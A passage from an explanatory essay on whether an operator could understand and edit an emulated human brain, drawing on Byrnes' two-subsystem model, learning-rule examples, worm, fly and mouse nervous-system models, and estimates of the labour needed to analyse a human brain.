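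Smigrodzki and Hanson disagreed in March 2016 about what follows from this. In a message that Smigrodzki quotes, Hanson had written that even 100 megabytes of code can be very complex, and that deciphering it could take "an awful long time" if it was undocumented and tangled. Printed as text, 100 megabytes would fill about 50,000 pages. Smigrodzki answered that the cortex most likely runs one fairly uniform procedure, which governs both its moment-to-moment work and its rewiring. He compared it to AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten one of the world's best Go players. A description of how AlphaGo learns would be many times shorter than a description of the program after millions of games. He also thought that the hardwired lower parts of the brain probably took more genetic information to specify than the much larger cortex.

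Smigrodzki did not share Hanson's worry about a small but complicated remainder, because he thought the hardwired parts process information from the gut and control its movements, while the cortex and the regions that work with it do the thinking. He guessed that as little as 9 kilobytes of code, or four or five printed pages, might separate a chimpanzee's intelligence from a human's.

Even if the guess is right, those pages would make sense only to someone who already understood the chimpanzee's brain, just as the short instruction "double the number of layers" is useful only to someone who has the code for the network. Smigrodzki was also thinking about how to build an intelligent machine, which may not need the rest of the brain. An operator who wants to change an emulated person has to keep the rest, and may find that it influences what the cortex learns.

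### A learning system and a set of drives

That influence is central to the work of Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Byrnes divides the whole brain into two interacting systems. He describes them in *[Intro to brain-like AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the range of human abilities. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 percent of the brain. Byrnes thinks its outputs are useless at first and become useful through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn in this way. It contains innate reactions and drives, which Byrnes compares to the part of a tax program that lists which form each state requires.

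The steering subsystem also sends signals that train the learning subsystem. The same learning program can master chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning. Byrnes suggests that a person's cortex and a squirrel's could run similar learning procedures, but the person's brainstem rewards gaining status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. Asterisk's author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many such specific objectives to train different parts of the cortex.

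If Byrnes is right, Smigrodzki dismissed the part of the brain that determines what a person learns to want. An operator who changed that part would change much else, although there are limits to what a drive can contain. For example, a mouse runs away when a dark shape expands above it, which often means that a bird is diving. The genes can't connect the visual cortex to this escape reaction, because the cortex learns its patterns after birth and the genome doesn't specify which of its neurons will respond to such a shape. The brainstem therefore has its own, cruder visual system. Similarly, an operator could not simply give the emulated man an innate drive to stay out of debt, because no circuit in his hypothalamus represents debt. The operator would have to find the cortical patterns that do, and they would differ from person to person.

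Maps of cell types lend some support to this division. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review article not yet peer-reviewed, compares recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes they use. The atlases show that the cortex, cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus mostly repeat the same few types, although one researcher had estimated that the cortex alone might contain 1,000. The hypothalamus and brainstem have many specialised types. Chen and Macosko explain this with the example of swallowing, which requires dozens of head muscles to contract in sequence and in time with the animal's breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway.

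The atlases do not confirm everything Byrnes claims. The cortex's small number of cell types is what one would expect if it ran a general learning procedure, but the same cell type could still take part in many different procedures. For example, the chip Jonas and Kording studied had only one type of transistor, which made up registers, adders and a decoder.

### Whether 20,000 genes make the brain a short list

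Some advocates of reverse engineering, including Byrnes, use the number of genes to estimate the size of the task. About 20,000 protein-coding genes have to build the whole body, including the brain, so Byrnes thinks the brain can have at most hundreds to the low thousands of functional components, meaning circuits or procedures that each do a distinct job. If so, researchers could in principle study them one at a time.

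The gene count alone does not establish this limit, because genes work in combination. Ten genes that a cell can switch on or off independently allow 1,024 kinds of cell, and 20 allow over a million. The stricter limit is that the genome must also specify which combination each cell uses and keep those instructions from being lost to mutation. The instructions lie largely in DNA that does not code for proteins, and Lillicrap and Kording admit that nobody can know how much information it conveys. The atlases are a better test. They identify thousands of distinct cell populations, and Chen and Macosko describe the steering regions as collections of hundreds of small circuits, each with its own cell types. That fits Byrnes' estimate reasonably well, although the numbers come from mice.

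A short list can still contain very difficult items, as Byrnes himself argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design an electronic circuit that did something that seemed impossible with only 37 logic gates. The circuit worked differently on supposedly identical chips, some of its transistors did not act as simple switches, and parts seem to have affected one another through stray electromagnetic fields or the power supply. Biological evolution had no more reason than Thompson's program to keep a brain's parts separate.

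Byrnes answers that people can usually find out what a circuit is for without finding out how it works. After decades of research, nobody can fully explain how some thirty neurons in a lobster produce its feeding rhythm, but a programmer can produce a similar rhythm with one line of code. He writes in *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished* that understanding the brain well enough to build a similar AI is like knowing how to train an image-recognition network, while understanding it completely is like also being able to explain every weight in the trained network and the physics of the chips it runs on.

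Byrnes is most confident of this for the cortex, where he expects an intelligible reason for any detail that makes learning work better. He is much less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution could have kept a reflex that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, and there may be no tidy description of what such a reflex computes. According to the atlases, most of the brain's distinct parts are in these regions, where his method works least well. He estimates that scientists carefully characterise about ten of the few thousand neuron groups there each year. At that rate the work would take centuries, and Hanson's "awful long time" would be about right. Full access to an emulation should make each group much quicker to study, but some may still have no intelligible explanation.

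### An emulation supplies the result

Gao and Ganguli noted that researchers who train an artificial network know its connections, the behaviour of every unit, the learning rule and every training example. They still considered it an open question what would count as understanding such a network. An operator with an emulated brain would know less, because a scan could provide the connections and perhaps the neurons' behaviour, but not the experiences that shaped them. The operator would know the learning rule only if the modellers had already worked it out.

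A small example shows why the finished connections are not enough. Suppose a neuron receives an input x through a connection of strength w, so that its output is wx. A second signal t, perhaps from another part of the brain, represents the output it should have produced. After each experience, the connection changes by a small fraction η of some quantity. Two possible rules are:

Rule A: change = η(t − wx)x

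Rule B: change = η(xt − w)

Rule A changes the connection until the output matches t. Rule B makes the connection reflect how strongly the input and t occur together. The table shows the value w settles at if the same experience repeats many times.

| Experience | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, t = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x = 2, t = 2 | 1 | 4 |

If the man has only ever had experiences like the one in the top row, his scan will show w = 2 whichever rule his brain follows, but the rules predict very different results once his circumstances change. The operator can't find out which rule his brain follows by giving the emulation experiences from the bottom row, because the emulation will follow whatever rule the modellers put into it. Identifying the rule requires watching connections change in living tissue, or in a brain that researchers have recorded before and after learning.

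If the emulation contains the right rule, the operator can investigate what the rule achieves. For example, he can start two copies of the man from one snapshot, teach both the same card game, and block a suspected teaching signal in one. The difference in their connections the next day would show what the signal contributes. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists ask which objective and learning rule would have produced the activity they measure. They also recommend experiments like this one, which disturb the signals that matter for learning rather than those that matter for the task.

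### Raising a new mind

Knowing how a brain learns would not by itself improve the man who fears dogs. When engineers change a network's learning rule, they usually discard the old weights, start from random numbers, and train again. The equivalent for a brain would be to grow an emulated infant with the new rule and raise it. The result might be a remarkable mind, but it would be a different person, just as identical twins are different people even when they grow up in the same home.

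It would also be slow. Running many copies at once wouldn't shorten a childhood, because each stage of learning builds on earlier ones, as when a child learns to read using words it already knows. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a living brain could reach the age of twenty in about a week, but it would need a body, surroundings and caregivers that ran equally fast. Engineers find out which architectures work by training many networks that turn out badly, so the operator would probably have to repeat the childhood many times, and each failure would be a person with a damaged mind.

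Chen and Macosko's account suggests that the most promising design change would be a larger cortex. They argue that evolution doubled its size in the human line within about six million years, mainly by producing more copies of the same units, and compare this to AI developers adding layers to a network without changing its code. A small change to the learning rule that made brains better at everything would probably have spread long ago, because evolution has had a very long time to try such changes. But the birth canal and the food that extra neurons need have limited the size of living brains. An emulation would have neither limit, though its owner would pay for the extra computing.

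Adding cortex to an adult would be harder than growing it in an infant, because the new units would have no useful connections to the old ones and the adult's existing skills would work without them. The adult might learn to use the new units over years, or they might only add noise, and there is no good reason to expect one outcome over the other.

### Altering an adult

Changing the learning rule in the man's existing brain would keep his memories, at least at first. The simplest change is to how fast he learns, which an operator could treat as a minor adjustment and test on thousands of copies. If he learned faster, a few months with a friendly dog might end a fear of dogs that has lasted for years.

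However, fast learning can overwrite old memories. Suppose that each new experience moves a connection a fraction η of the way towards some new value. After n experiences, (1 − η)ⁿ of the old value remains. After 100 experiences, that is about 37 percent if η is 0.01, but only 0.6 percent if η is 0.05. Real brains protect old memories in ways this formula ignores, for example by making some connections harder to change than others. An operator who sped up learning without understanding those protections could easily leave the man able to learn quickly but with a poor memory of his own life. Smigrodzki's proposal for rejuvenating old emulations would face this problem.

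The operator could change a drive instead. Drives normally change in strength in adults, and Chen and Macosko mention puberty, body fat and social dominance as triggers. The learning subsystem then adapts to the new drive through ordinary experience, so nobody has to raise a new person. Drives may also be easier to find than memories. Stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents makes them thirsty or itchy, or produces something like social isolation, and people have reported despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated their hypothalamus or midbrain. But a drive affects everything a person learns afterwards. A man with a stronger desire for company might go walking with a friend who owns a dog, but he might also stay in a bad marriage.

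Finally, the operator could ignore the brain's own learning rule and train the emulation the way engineers train an artificial network. He would show the man a dog and measure how far his pulse rose above the desired level. A program would then calculate, for every connection, whether making it slightly stronger or weaker would have slowed the pulse, and adjust it accordingly. After enough repetitions, the man should stay calm around dogs. The operator would not need to know where the fear is or how the brain normally learns.

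This would probably work best for quick reactions. Because a neuron either fires or does not, slightly changing a connection may have no effect until the change is large enough to add a spike, although researchers can use smooth approximations of spikes in the calculation. Chaos is a worse obstacle over long periods because it hides what any one connection contributed, so it is hard to see how the method could teach someone patience. The method also improves only what the operator measures. Training might calm the man around dogs by weakening the link between alarm and his heart, which would slow his pulse but leave him just as frightened. Engineers run similar risks when they train a language model further, but they can test the new version and go back to the old one. The operator can restore a snapshot too, but doing so would erase whatever the altered man has lived through since.

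### Who could use a partial result

Someone who knew how the cortex learns could use that knowledge without emulating any particular person. This worries some opponents of emulation research, who expect working models of parts of the brain, such as a patch of cortex that learns, to come well before a whole emulation. Other people could make many copies of such a part and train the result, without caring whether it resembled a person. The opponents expect this to speed up the development of AI that nobody can control.

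They think that gaps in the data would make matters worse. A team that could not measure a learning rule might train a substitute until the emulation performed well. Far more rules would perform well than would match a particular person's brain, so the emulation might behave like him for thirty seconds but less and less like him over days. The team would also have developed a procedure for turning any partial emulation into an effective machine. Supporters of emulation look forward to some of the same results. Asimov Press describes emulations as a tool for discovering nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere".

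Byrnes agrees that a project to build a complete human emulation would probably do harm, but he judges each kind of research by what it reveals. A connectome records the state of a brain at one moment, which shows a good deal about what an animal has learned but little about how it learns. Neuroscientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex already, so he expects a complete map of it to add little that AI developers could use. He thinks a map would help much more with the hypothalamus and brainstem, where the wiring is innate and most neuron groups are still poorly understood. He wants to know how those groups produce compassion and other social instincts so that designers could try to build them into AI. To show why these instincts matter, he gives the example of the high-functioning sociopath, who understands the world well but lacks some of the usual motives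 for being kind.

His opponents reply that people can copy an algorithm without understanding it. Engineers have every weight of their language models but no general theory of intelligence, and they still make the models bigger. The objection is fair for an emulated cortex that keeps learning, but much weaker for a static map or an emulation that reproduces a few seconds of electrical activity. Copying either of these would give an AI developer little that current language models lack, and it would not help an operator improve the man's ability to learn. Both the developer and the operator need the rules by which the connections change.

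## Practising on worm, fly and mouse models

Nobody can try any of this on an emulated human yet, but researchers have built models of all or part of the nervous systems of worms, flies and mice. They have full access to these models and can compare the predictions with living animals. This makes the models good practice for finding out how much data and access help researchers understand a nervous system.

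### What a worm's wiring leaves out

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Biologists published a map of the connections between these neurons in 1986, after 15 years of tracing them by hand through electron microscope pictures. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms. But a wiring map does not show how strong each connection is, and it does not always show whether a connection excites or inhibits.

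Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly measured how activating one neuron affects others. They genetically altered worms so that a pulse of light could activate one chosen neuron while a microscope recorded calcium levels throughout the head. Calcium rises when a neuron is active. They held each worm still for up to 40 minutes and activated a neuron every 30 seconds. From 113 worms they got results for 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, about 6 percent, activating one neuron changed the other's activity reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

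To see whether the wiring could have predicted this, they simulated the network and activated its neurons one at a time. They took connection strengths from the wiring map and inferred whether each connection excites or inhibits from the genes each neuron uses. Pairs with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger measured one, but overall the predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. The team then let a program choose the best strength and sign for every mapped connection, which improved the fit a little but still left it poor.

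One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that spread through the surrounding fluid, as oxytocin neurons do. A worm neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have no effect on three other types of neuron, but all three responded strongly. They have receptors for neuropeptides (small protein-like signalling molecules) that RID produces. In mutant worms that cannot release such chemicals normally, the responses were weak or absent. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, some within seconds.

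The measured map was also better than the wiring at predicting which neurons' activity rises and falls together in an undisturbed worm. But the map has limits. The altered worms crawled at a fifth of normal speed or less, even before the researchers immobilised them. Activating the same neuron produced different responses on different occasions, sometimes in opposite directions. The map also shows the effects of activating one neuron at a time, which may not reveal what happens when several are active together.

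### Worms that crawl in a computer

Zanichelli and colleagues describe several attempts to simulate the worm. OpenWorm, a community project begun in 2011, models everything from ion channels to the moving body, but its neurons drive the muscles and get no sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds that feedback. It has 136 neurons, each divided into tiny compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. Its builders had detailed electrical recordings for only five neurons, so they estimated the properties of the others by grouping similar neurons. A program then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms.

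The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as a real one does. When its builders removed the neurons' branches or the connections between neurons, the overall activity broke down and the worm moved forward less well. Like disabling transistors in the chip, these removals show that the parts matter but not how they steer the worm.

The model in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* is smaller, covering a core group of neurons that control crawling, and its builders drew a finding from it that they could state in a sentence. With no input, the neurons for forward crawling settled at a higher level of activity than those for reversing, so the network has a built-in bias towards going forward. An earlier study of the worm's network had found the same bias. The builders also stimulated the model's neurons one by one to compare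 the results with Randi and colleagues' measurements.

Other researchers trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms without modelling the biology. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these networks predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Doubling the training data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57, which suggests that predictions covering two minutes would need about 8,400 worms.

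In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed a more direct route. They want to perturb the worm's neurons systematically, work out how each one turns its inputs into outputs, and use the results to simulate everything the worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the project expects to need thousands of hours of experiments but has not published an exact figure. For comparison, Randi and colleagues recorded at most 75 hours from 113 worms.

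If the project succeeds, anyone could change a neuron's rule in the simulation, run it and see what the altered worm does. With only 300 neurons, a computer might find by trial and error which rules to change to produce a particular new habit. Trial and error would not work for a human brain, so it matters whether the worm project also explains why the rules have their effects.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

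An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons in its brain, and researchers have mapped their connections too. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a model of the whole brain. Another program had already predicted from the microscope images which transmitter each neuron uses, so they knew roughly which neurons excite and which inhibit. Otherwise, every neuron follows the same two equations:

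T · dv/dt = g − (v − V₀)

τ · dg/dt = −g

v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other neurons. The constants T (20 milliseconds) and τ (5 milliseconds) set how quickly the voltage and the input fade. When a neuron fires, g in each neuron it connects to jumps up by 0.275 millivolts per synapse (contact point) if the firing neuron is excitatory, or down by the same amount if it is inhibitory. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and returns to its resting voltage.

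A single spike through one synapse therefore raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron fires only if about 160 synapses deliver spikes at once, or if fewer do so repeatedly in quick succession. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the figure of 0.275.

The team tuned this number on the feeding circuit. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouth, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. The team chose the number so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make MN9 fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. The link from sugar to feeding is therefore partly built in. The wiring still mattered, because the real wiring activated MN9 every time, while only 1 of 100 simulations did so when the team shuffled the connection strengths at random.

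The team then activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one type at a time, and noted which ones made MN9 fire. They bred flies in which light activates the same types and watched whether each fly lifted its proboscis.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis not lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted lifting | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lifting | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types. Guessing "no" every time would have been right about 92, so the more impressive result is that ten of the model's eleven predictions of lifting were correct. Across 164 predictions of all kinds, 91 percent agreed with experiments. Excluding this test, 84 percent did.

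Some of the model's predictions were new. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to mild salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. When the team activated them in living flies, fewer flies extended their proboscis to weak sugar, but strong sugar still triggered the response.

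The model also predicted how touch neurons affect the circuit for cleaning the antennae. Two groups of these neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to a neuron that triggers cleaning, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only JO-CE would activate this neuron strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this, although the direct connections in the wiring map suggest that both groups would activate it. In the model, JO-F also excites three neurons that inhibit the same target. When the team silenced those three in the simulation, JO-F activated the target.

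Of the changes made to the worm and fly models, this one comes closest to an edit based on an understood mechanism. The researchers identified an obstacle, removed it and produced a response the model did not have before. But they have not tried the edit in a living fly, and activating JO-F already makes real flies clean their antennae, presumably by another route. Like most changes to these models, it was meant to test an explanation, not to give the animal a new ability.

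The model's mistakes are just as informative. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies lift the proboscis, but in the model it does nothing. Phantom probably inhibits a neuron that inhibits the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron is silent until something activates it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but not in the model. Blocking a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, only in Usnea, affected flies much as silencing Usnea does, so the mismatch was probably due to a chemical signal missing from the map.

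### How many experiments a fly would need

Randi and colleagues directly measured how most pairs of neurons in the worm's head affect each other. Doing the same for the whole fly brain would mean testing about 20 billion pairs. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the connectome to rule out most of them. Only about 0.01 percent of pairs have synapses between them, so about 2 million are left if neurons without a connection have no substantial direct effect on each other.

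The same work suggests that the fly brain's activity is best described in terms of small, independent groups of neurons, so that stimulating one group has little effect on the others. This would support Smigrodzki's view that brains are modular, and would make it easier to edit one function without disturbing the rest. But the result comes from an analysis of the wiring under simplified assumptions about how neurons behave, and researchers still have to test it in flies. Such an analysis could miss some interactions, because some neurons in the worm affect one another quickly without any connection, though these signals may be slower, weaker or more local in a larger brain.

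### Same wiring, opposite answers

Shiu and colleagues gave every synapse the same strength. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues let strengths vary between types of neuron and found them by training their model on a task. The model covers the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, but neurons of the same type share their properties, which leaves only 734 unknown parameters. Without using any recordings of neurons, the researchers trained these parameters on film clips until a small decoding network could estimate from the model's activity how each part of the scene was moving.

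They did this 50 times to produce 50 different models, then compared the ten that performed best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Biologists know whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or to darkening, and the typical prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. In the models, cells called T4 and T5 also responded to motion in particular directions, while the cells that feed into them did not, as experiments had found.

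The models suggest how a T4c cell, one of the four types of T4, detects upward motion. Cells that respond to brightening excite it from the middle of its field of view. Others, including a type called Mi4, inhibit it from higher up, after a delay. A bright edge moving upwards reaches the middle first, so the T4c cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving downwards triggers the inhibition first, but the delay means that the inhibition arrives together with the excitation and cancels it. This agrees with voltage recordings from flies. A designer could also use this explanation, since reversing the arrangement should reverse the preferred direction.

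Some of the 50 models did reverse it. In one group, the T4c cells preferred upward motion, as they do in flies. In another, they preferred downward motion, and in a third they had no preference. All three groups had the same wiring and did the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. In the models with the wrong preference, Mi4 responded to darkening and another input cell, Mi9, responded to brightening, the reverse of what happens in flies. If a researcher measures only the T4c cell in a fly and discards the models that don't match, the remaining models also predict the responses of Mi4 and Mi9 correctly.

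A small calculation shows why a known wiring diagram and a known task can leave this much freedom. Suppose neuron A multiplies a signal u by p, and neuron B then multiplies the result by q. The task requires an output of 6u, so p = 2 and q = 3 works, and so does p = 1 and q = 6. When u is 1, A's activity is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The wiring and behaviour are the same in both cases, but a single recording of A gives p, and q must then be 6/p.

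According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, theorists studying the same problem in larger networks have found that one wiring diagram often allows many different patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can show which one is real. A few recordings would not be enough in a long chain in which every neuron had its own unknown multiplier. In a network full of loops, though, each neuron's activity depends on the properties of many others, so recording one neuron gives information about all of them. This fits Gao and Ganguli's result that a fairly small recording can be enough even in a large brain.

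Having few connections also helps. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then treated them as brains whose wiring they knew but whose connection strengths they had to recover by training. The recovered network's activity had a median correlation of 0.85 with the original when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80 percent did. If the researchers also had rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in every case. Real brains have sparse connections, and the number of synapses between two neurons gives some indication of strength.

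An emulator could therefore fill in many missing numbers without measuring every neuron. But this method needs a task to train on, and it worked here because biologists already knew that this part of the fly's brain detects motion.

### Bodies for simulated flies

A brain model needs a body before anyone can see it behave. Zanichelli and colleagues describe NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 65 body segments. Its first version learned to walk as real flies do, moving its legs in alternating groups of three. The 2024 version can also see and smell. It follows scent trails while avoiding obstacles, and it uses Lappalainen and colleagues' network for vision when it follows another fly. Another simulated fly, from 2025, can walk and fly, and in flight it can make sharp turns and follow winding trenches. It learned partly by imitating the recorded paths of real flies.

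These model flies are designed to produce behaviour, but they mostly do so with artificial networks that do not correspond to the fly's own neurons. Their control systems are therefore simulations rather than emulations under the 2008 definition.

Cowley and colleagues made an artificial network correspond more closely to the animal. They recorded 459 pairs of flies during courtship, after genetically silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in some of the males. Their network had one unit for each type. When the training data came from males with a silenced type, they set the matching unit to zero, so the network had to learn what each type contributes. The network was not trained on recordings of neural activity, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the responses of real neurons. That is a modest match, and it required experiments on living flies that a trained network alone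 could not replace.

### Designing pictures for a mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has mapped its whole brain. The largest piece that researchers have reconstructed in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. Most models of mouse visual cortex therefore learn from recordings of neural activity.

*A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* shows what such a model needs. The researchers recorded 29,608 neurons in six mice while showing each mouse 32,440 to 52,868 pictures of natural scenes over one to two hours. They trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response and tested it on 500 pictures that the mice had seen ten times each. They kept only the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably to the test pictures, so the results provide little information about the other half. They also studied two-layer models,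 which are easier to examine.

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) report a harder test in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. A foundation model is a large network that researchers train once on a lot of data and then adapt to many uses. Theirs predicts how neurons respond to kinds of stimulus that were not in its training data. A model that had only memorised typical responses to one kind of film would fail this test.

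*Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* calls such models digital twins, and explains that neuroscientists use them to develop hypotheses, which they then test in the model and in living animals. For example, a researcher can use the model to design a picture that should strongly excite a particular neuron. She starts from a random picture, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's predicted response, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it. She repeats this until the predicted response stops rising, then shows the picture to the mouse. If the real neuron responds more strongly to it than to ordinary pictures, the model has captured something about what the neuron prefers.

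Lappalainen and colleagues used a simpler method with their fly model, searching film clips for those that excited its T4c cells most. These cells respond to bright edges, but a dark disc followed by a bright edge moving upwards excited the model's cells more than a purely bright stimulus did. Others can test this prediction on flies.

A designed picture can reveal what a neuron responds to, but it changes only what the animal sees. A similar method might find a sound that calms the emulated man when he sees a dog, without anyone knowing how it works. But an operator could not use a network that only predicts responses to find which connections to alter so that he stays calm without the sound.

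Researchers have also used the mouse's wiring to build better artificial networks. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes work that used the positions, connections and activity of nearly 12,000 neurons in the reconstructed cubic millimetre to arrange an artificial network's units in space and set its initial weights. The resulting networks did better at decision-making tasks than networks without these constraints. The researchers used a brain to make something new mostly by copying its layout, and they did not need to know what any of the 12,000 neurons was for.

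### How the 2025 report rates these models

Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten scales, each for a property of what a model does or what it contains. Every model lacks some of these properties entirely. The table compares what a top score requires on several scales with what Shiu and colleagues' fly model contains.

| Scale | Top of the scale | The fly model |
|---|---|---|
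| Wiring | Complete and verified | Nearly complete for the brain |
| Number of neurons | About the whole body | About the whole brain |
| Cell types | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Excitatory and inhibitory |
| Neurons | Several compartments each | One point each |
| Changing connections | Full, including growth and loss | None |
| Chemical modulation | Interacting systems with feedback | None |
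| Timing | Microseconds or faster | Fast enough for spikes |

The fly model is strongest where a wiring map supplies the data. *Connectomes*, a review of research on wiring maps, describes such a simulation as "a twin of the wiring", run in a single state, rather than a twin of the living brain. The fly model's connections never change, so it can't show whether an edit would last or how the fly would learn afterwards. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that nobody has yet simulated a fly brain with normal background activity in all its neurons, and that no worm simulation includes neuropeptides.

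They consider the lack of agreed tests a problem for the whole field. They want tests to cover behaviour with a body and responses to deliberate disturbances, as well as the prediction of activity.

### Missing data and missing understanding

Most of the failures described so far come from missing data. The worm simulation went wrong partly because the wiring map lacks neuropeptides, and the fly model got Phantom wrong because its builders had no background firing rates. Some of the motion detectors preferred the wrong direction because nobody had supplied their connection strengths. The makers of an accurate human emulation would already have solved problems like these, and an operator could read these numbers from its memory.

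Gaps in understanding are harder to see in these models because researchers have mostly studied circuits they already knew a lot about. Shiu and colleagues' model covers 127,400 neurons, but they examined feeding and antennal cleaning because earlier experiments had identified the neurons that sense sugar or touch and those that move the mouth or start the cleaning. They could then look for the neurons in between. The model also calculates the activity of all the other neurons, but nobody can say what most of that activity is for. An operator with an emulated man would have the same problem with far more neurons. He could trace the path from the sight of a dog to a racing heart fairly well, because both ends are easy to identify. He would have much more trouble with envy or patience, because it is not clear where to start.

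The fly model could show how serious this problem is. Suppose a team gets the complete model, including every connection and voltage, but no neuron names or earlier experiments. Its task is to make the simulated fly extend its proboscis to a bitter taste without changing its response to sugar or its antennal cleaning. Before changing anything, the team must write down which connections it will alter and what will happen to MN9 and the neurons that start cleaning. The model itself is the target in this exercise, so its lack of neuropeptides and background activity doesn't matter. No data would be missing, so a better scan of the fly would not have helped if the team failed.

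## Scaling up to a human brain and handing the work to AI

The model of the fly brain contains about 127,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 675,000 times as many. A team that could reliably edit the fly model would still have to ask how much work a human brain requires, and who or what could do it.

### The size of the task

The amount of data is easier to estimate. If the operator records each neuron's state as one byte a thousand times a second, the emulated brain produces 86 terabytes a second, or about 7.4 exabytes (7.4 billion gigabytes) a day. Both assumptions are arbitrary. A model that tracks the voltages and chemicals in many compartments of each cell would produce far more. Recording only the spikes would produce 0.43 terabytes a second, 200 times less, if neurons fire once a second on average and each entry takes five bytes, which is enough to identify one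 neuron among 86 billion. The operator doesn't have to keep the recording, since he can replay any moment from a snapshot.

Labour is harder to save. Suppose somebody studies each neuron for one hour, and a person works 2,000 hours a year. The neurons then take 43 million person-years. But neurons may be the wrong thing to count, and the total changes enormously with the unit:

| Unit of study | Number | Person-years at one hour each |
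|---|---|---|
| Cell types | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| Effects of one cell type on another | 9 million | 4,500 |
| Learned patterns (a guess) | 10 million | 5,000 |
| Neurons | 86 billion | 43 million |
| Connections | 100 trillion | 50 billion |

The first row uses the roughly 3,000 cell types in atlases of the human brain. The second counts every ordered pair of types. The third takes its scale from language models, in which sparse autoencoders have found millions of features, but nobody has made a similar count for a brain.

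A year and a half is certainly too little time. Neuroscientists have studied some cell types for decades and still have more to learn about them. Even a perfect account of all 3,000 types would not explain why the man fears dogs and his sister does not.

The estimate of 43 million person-years is probably too high, because it assumes that no neuron resembles any other. The model of the fly's motion detectors worked well even though all its cells of one type behaved alike. An hour might also teach a researcher little about a neuron that responds to a mixture of things. Someone would then have to use the results, and reading each of the 86 billion reports for one minute would take another 717,000 person-years.

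The size of the task therefore depends on how far people can summarise a brain without losing what they need. Summarising circuits that are the same in everyone should lose little. Summarising what one person has learned may lose more, but editing a single fear requires only a small part of that information.

An operator could also make a thousand copies of an emulated neuroscientist and run them at a thousand times human speed. Together they would do a million person-years of work in a year and finish analysing the neurons in 43 years. But each copy would have worked for 43,000 years of its own time, and Hanson expects emulated minds to grow inflexible within a few centuries. The project would have to keep starting fresh copies, who would know about the earlier work only from their predecessors' notes.

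### Labelling parts and finding circuits

Language models already do some of this work on artificial networks. As Ahmed (2026) recounts in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, researchers have used GPT-4 to describe individual units in words, and have trained other language models to answer questions about a network's activations. There is plenty for them to read. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, point out that the Jacobian lens alone produces more text about a model's inner workings than the model itself writes. They regard inspecting such output as repetitive work that AI agents could take over. (An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, choosing for itself what to do next.)

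The usual scores for such labels do not measure whether anyone knows what the network does with the labeled part. Even features from random networks can get these scores.

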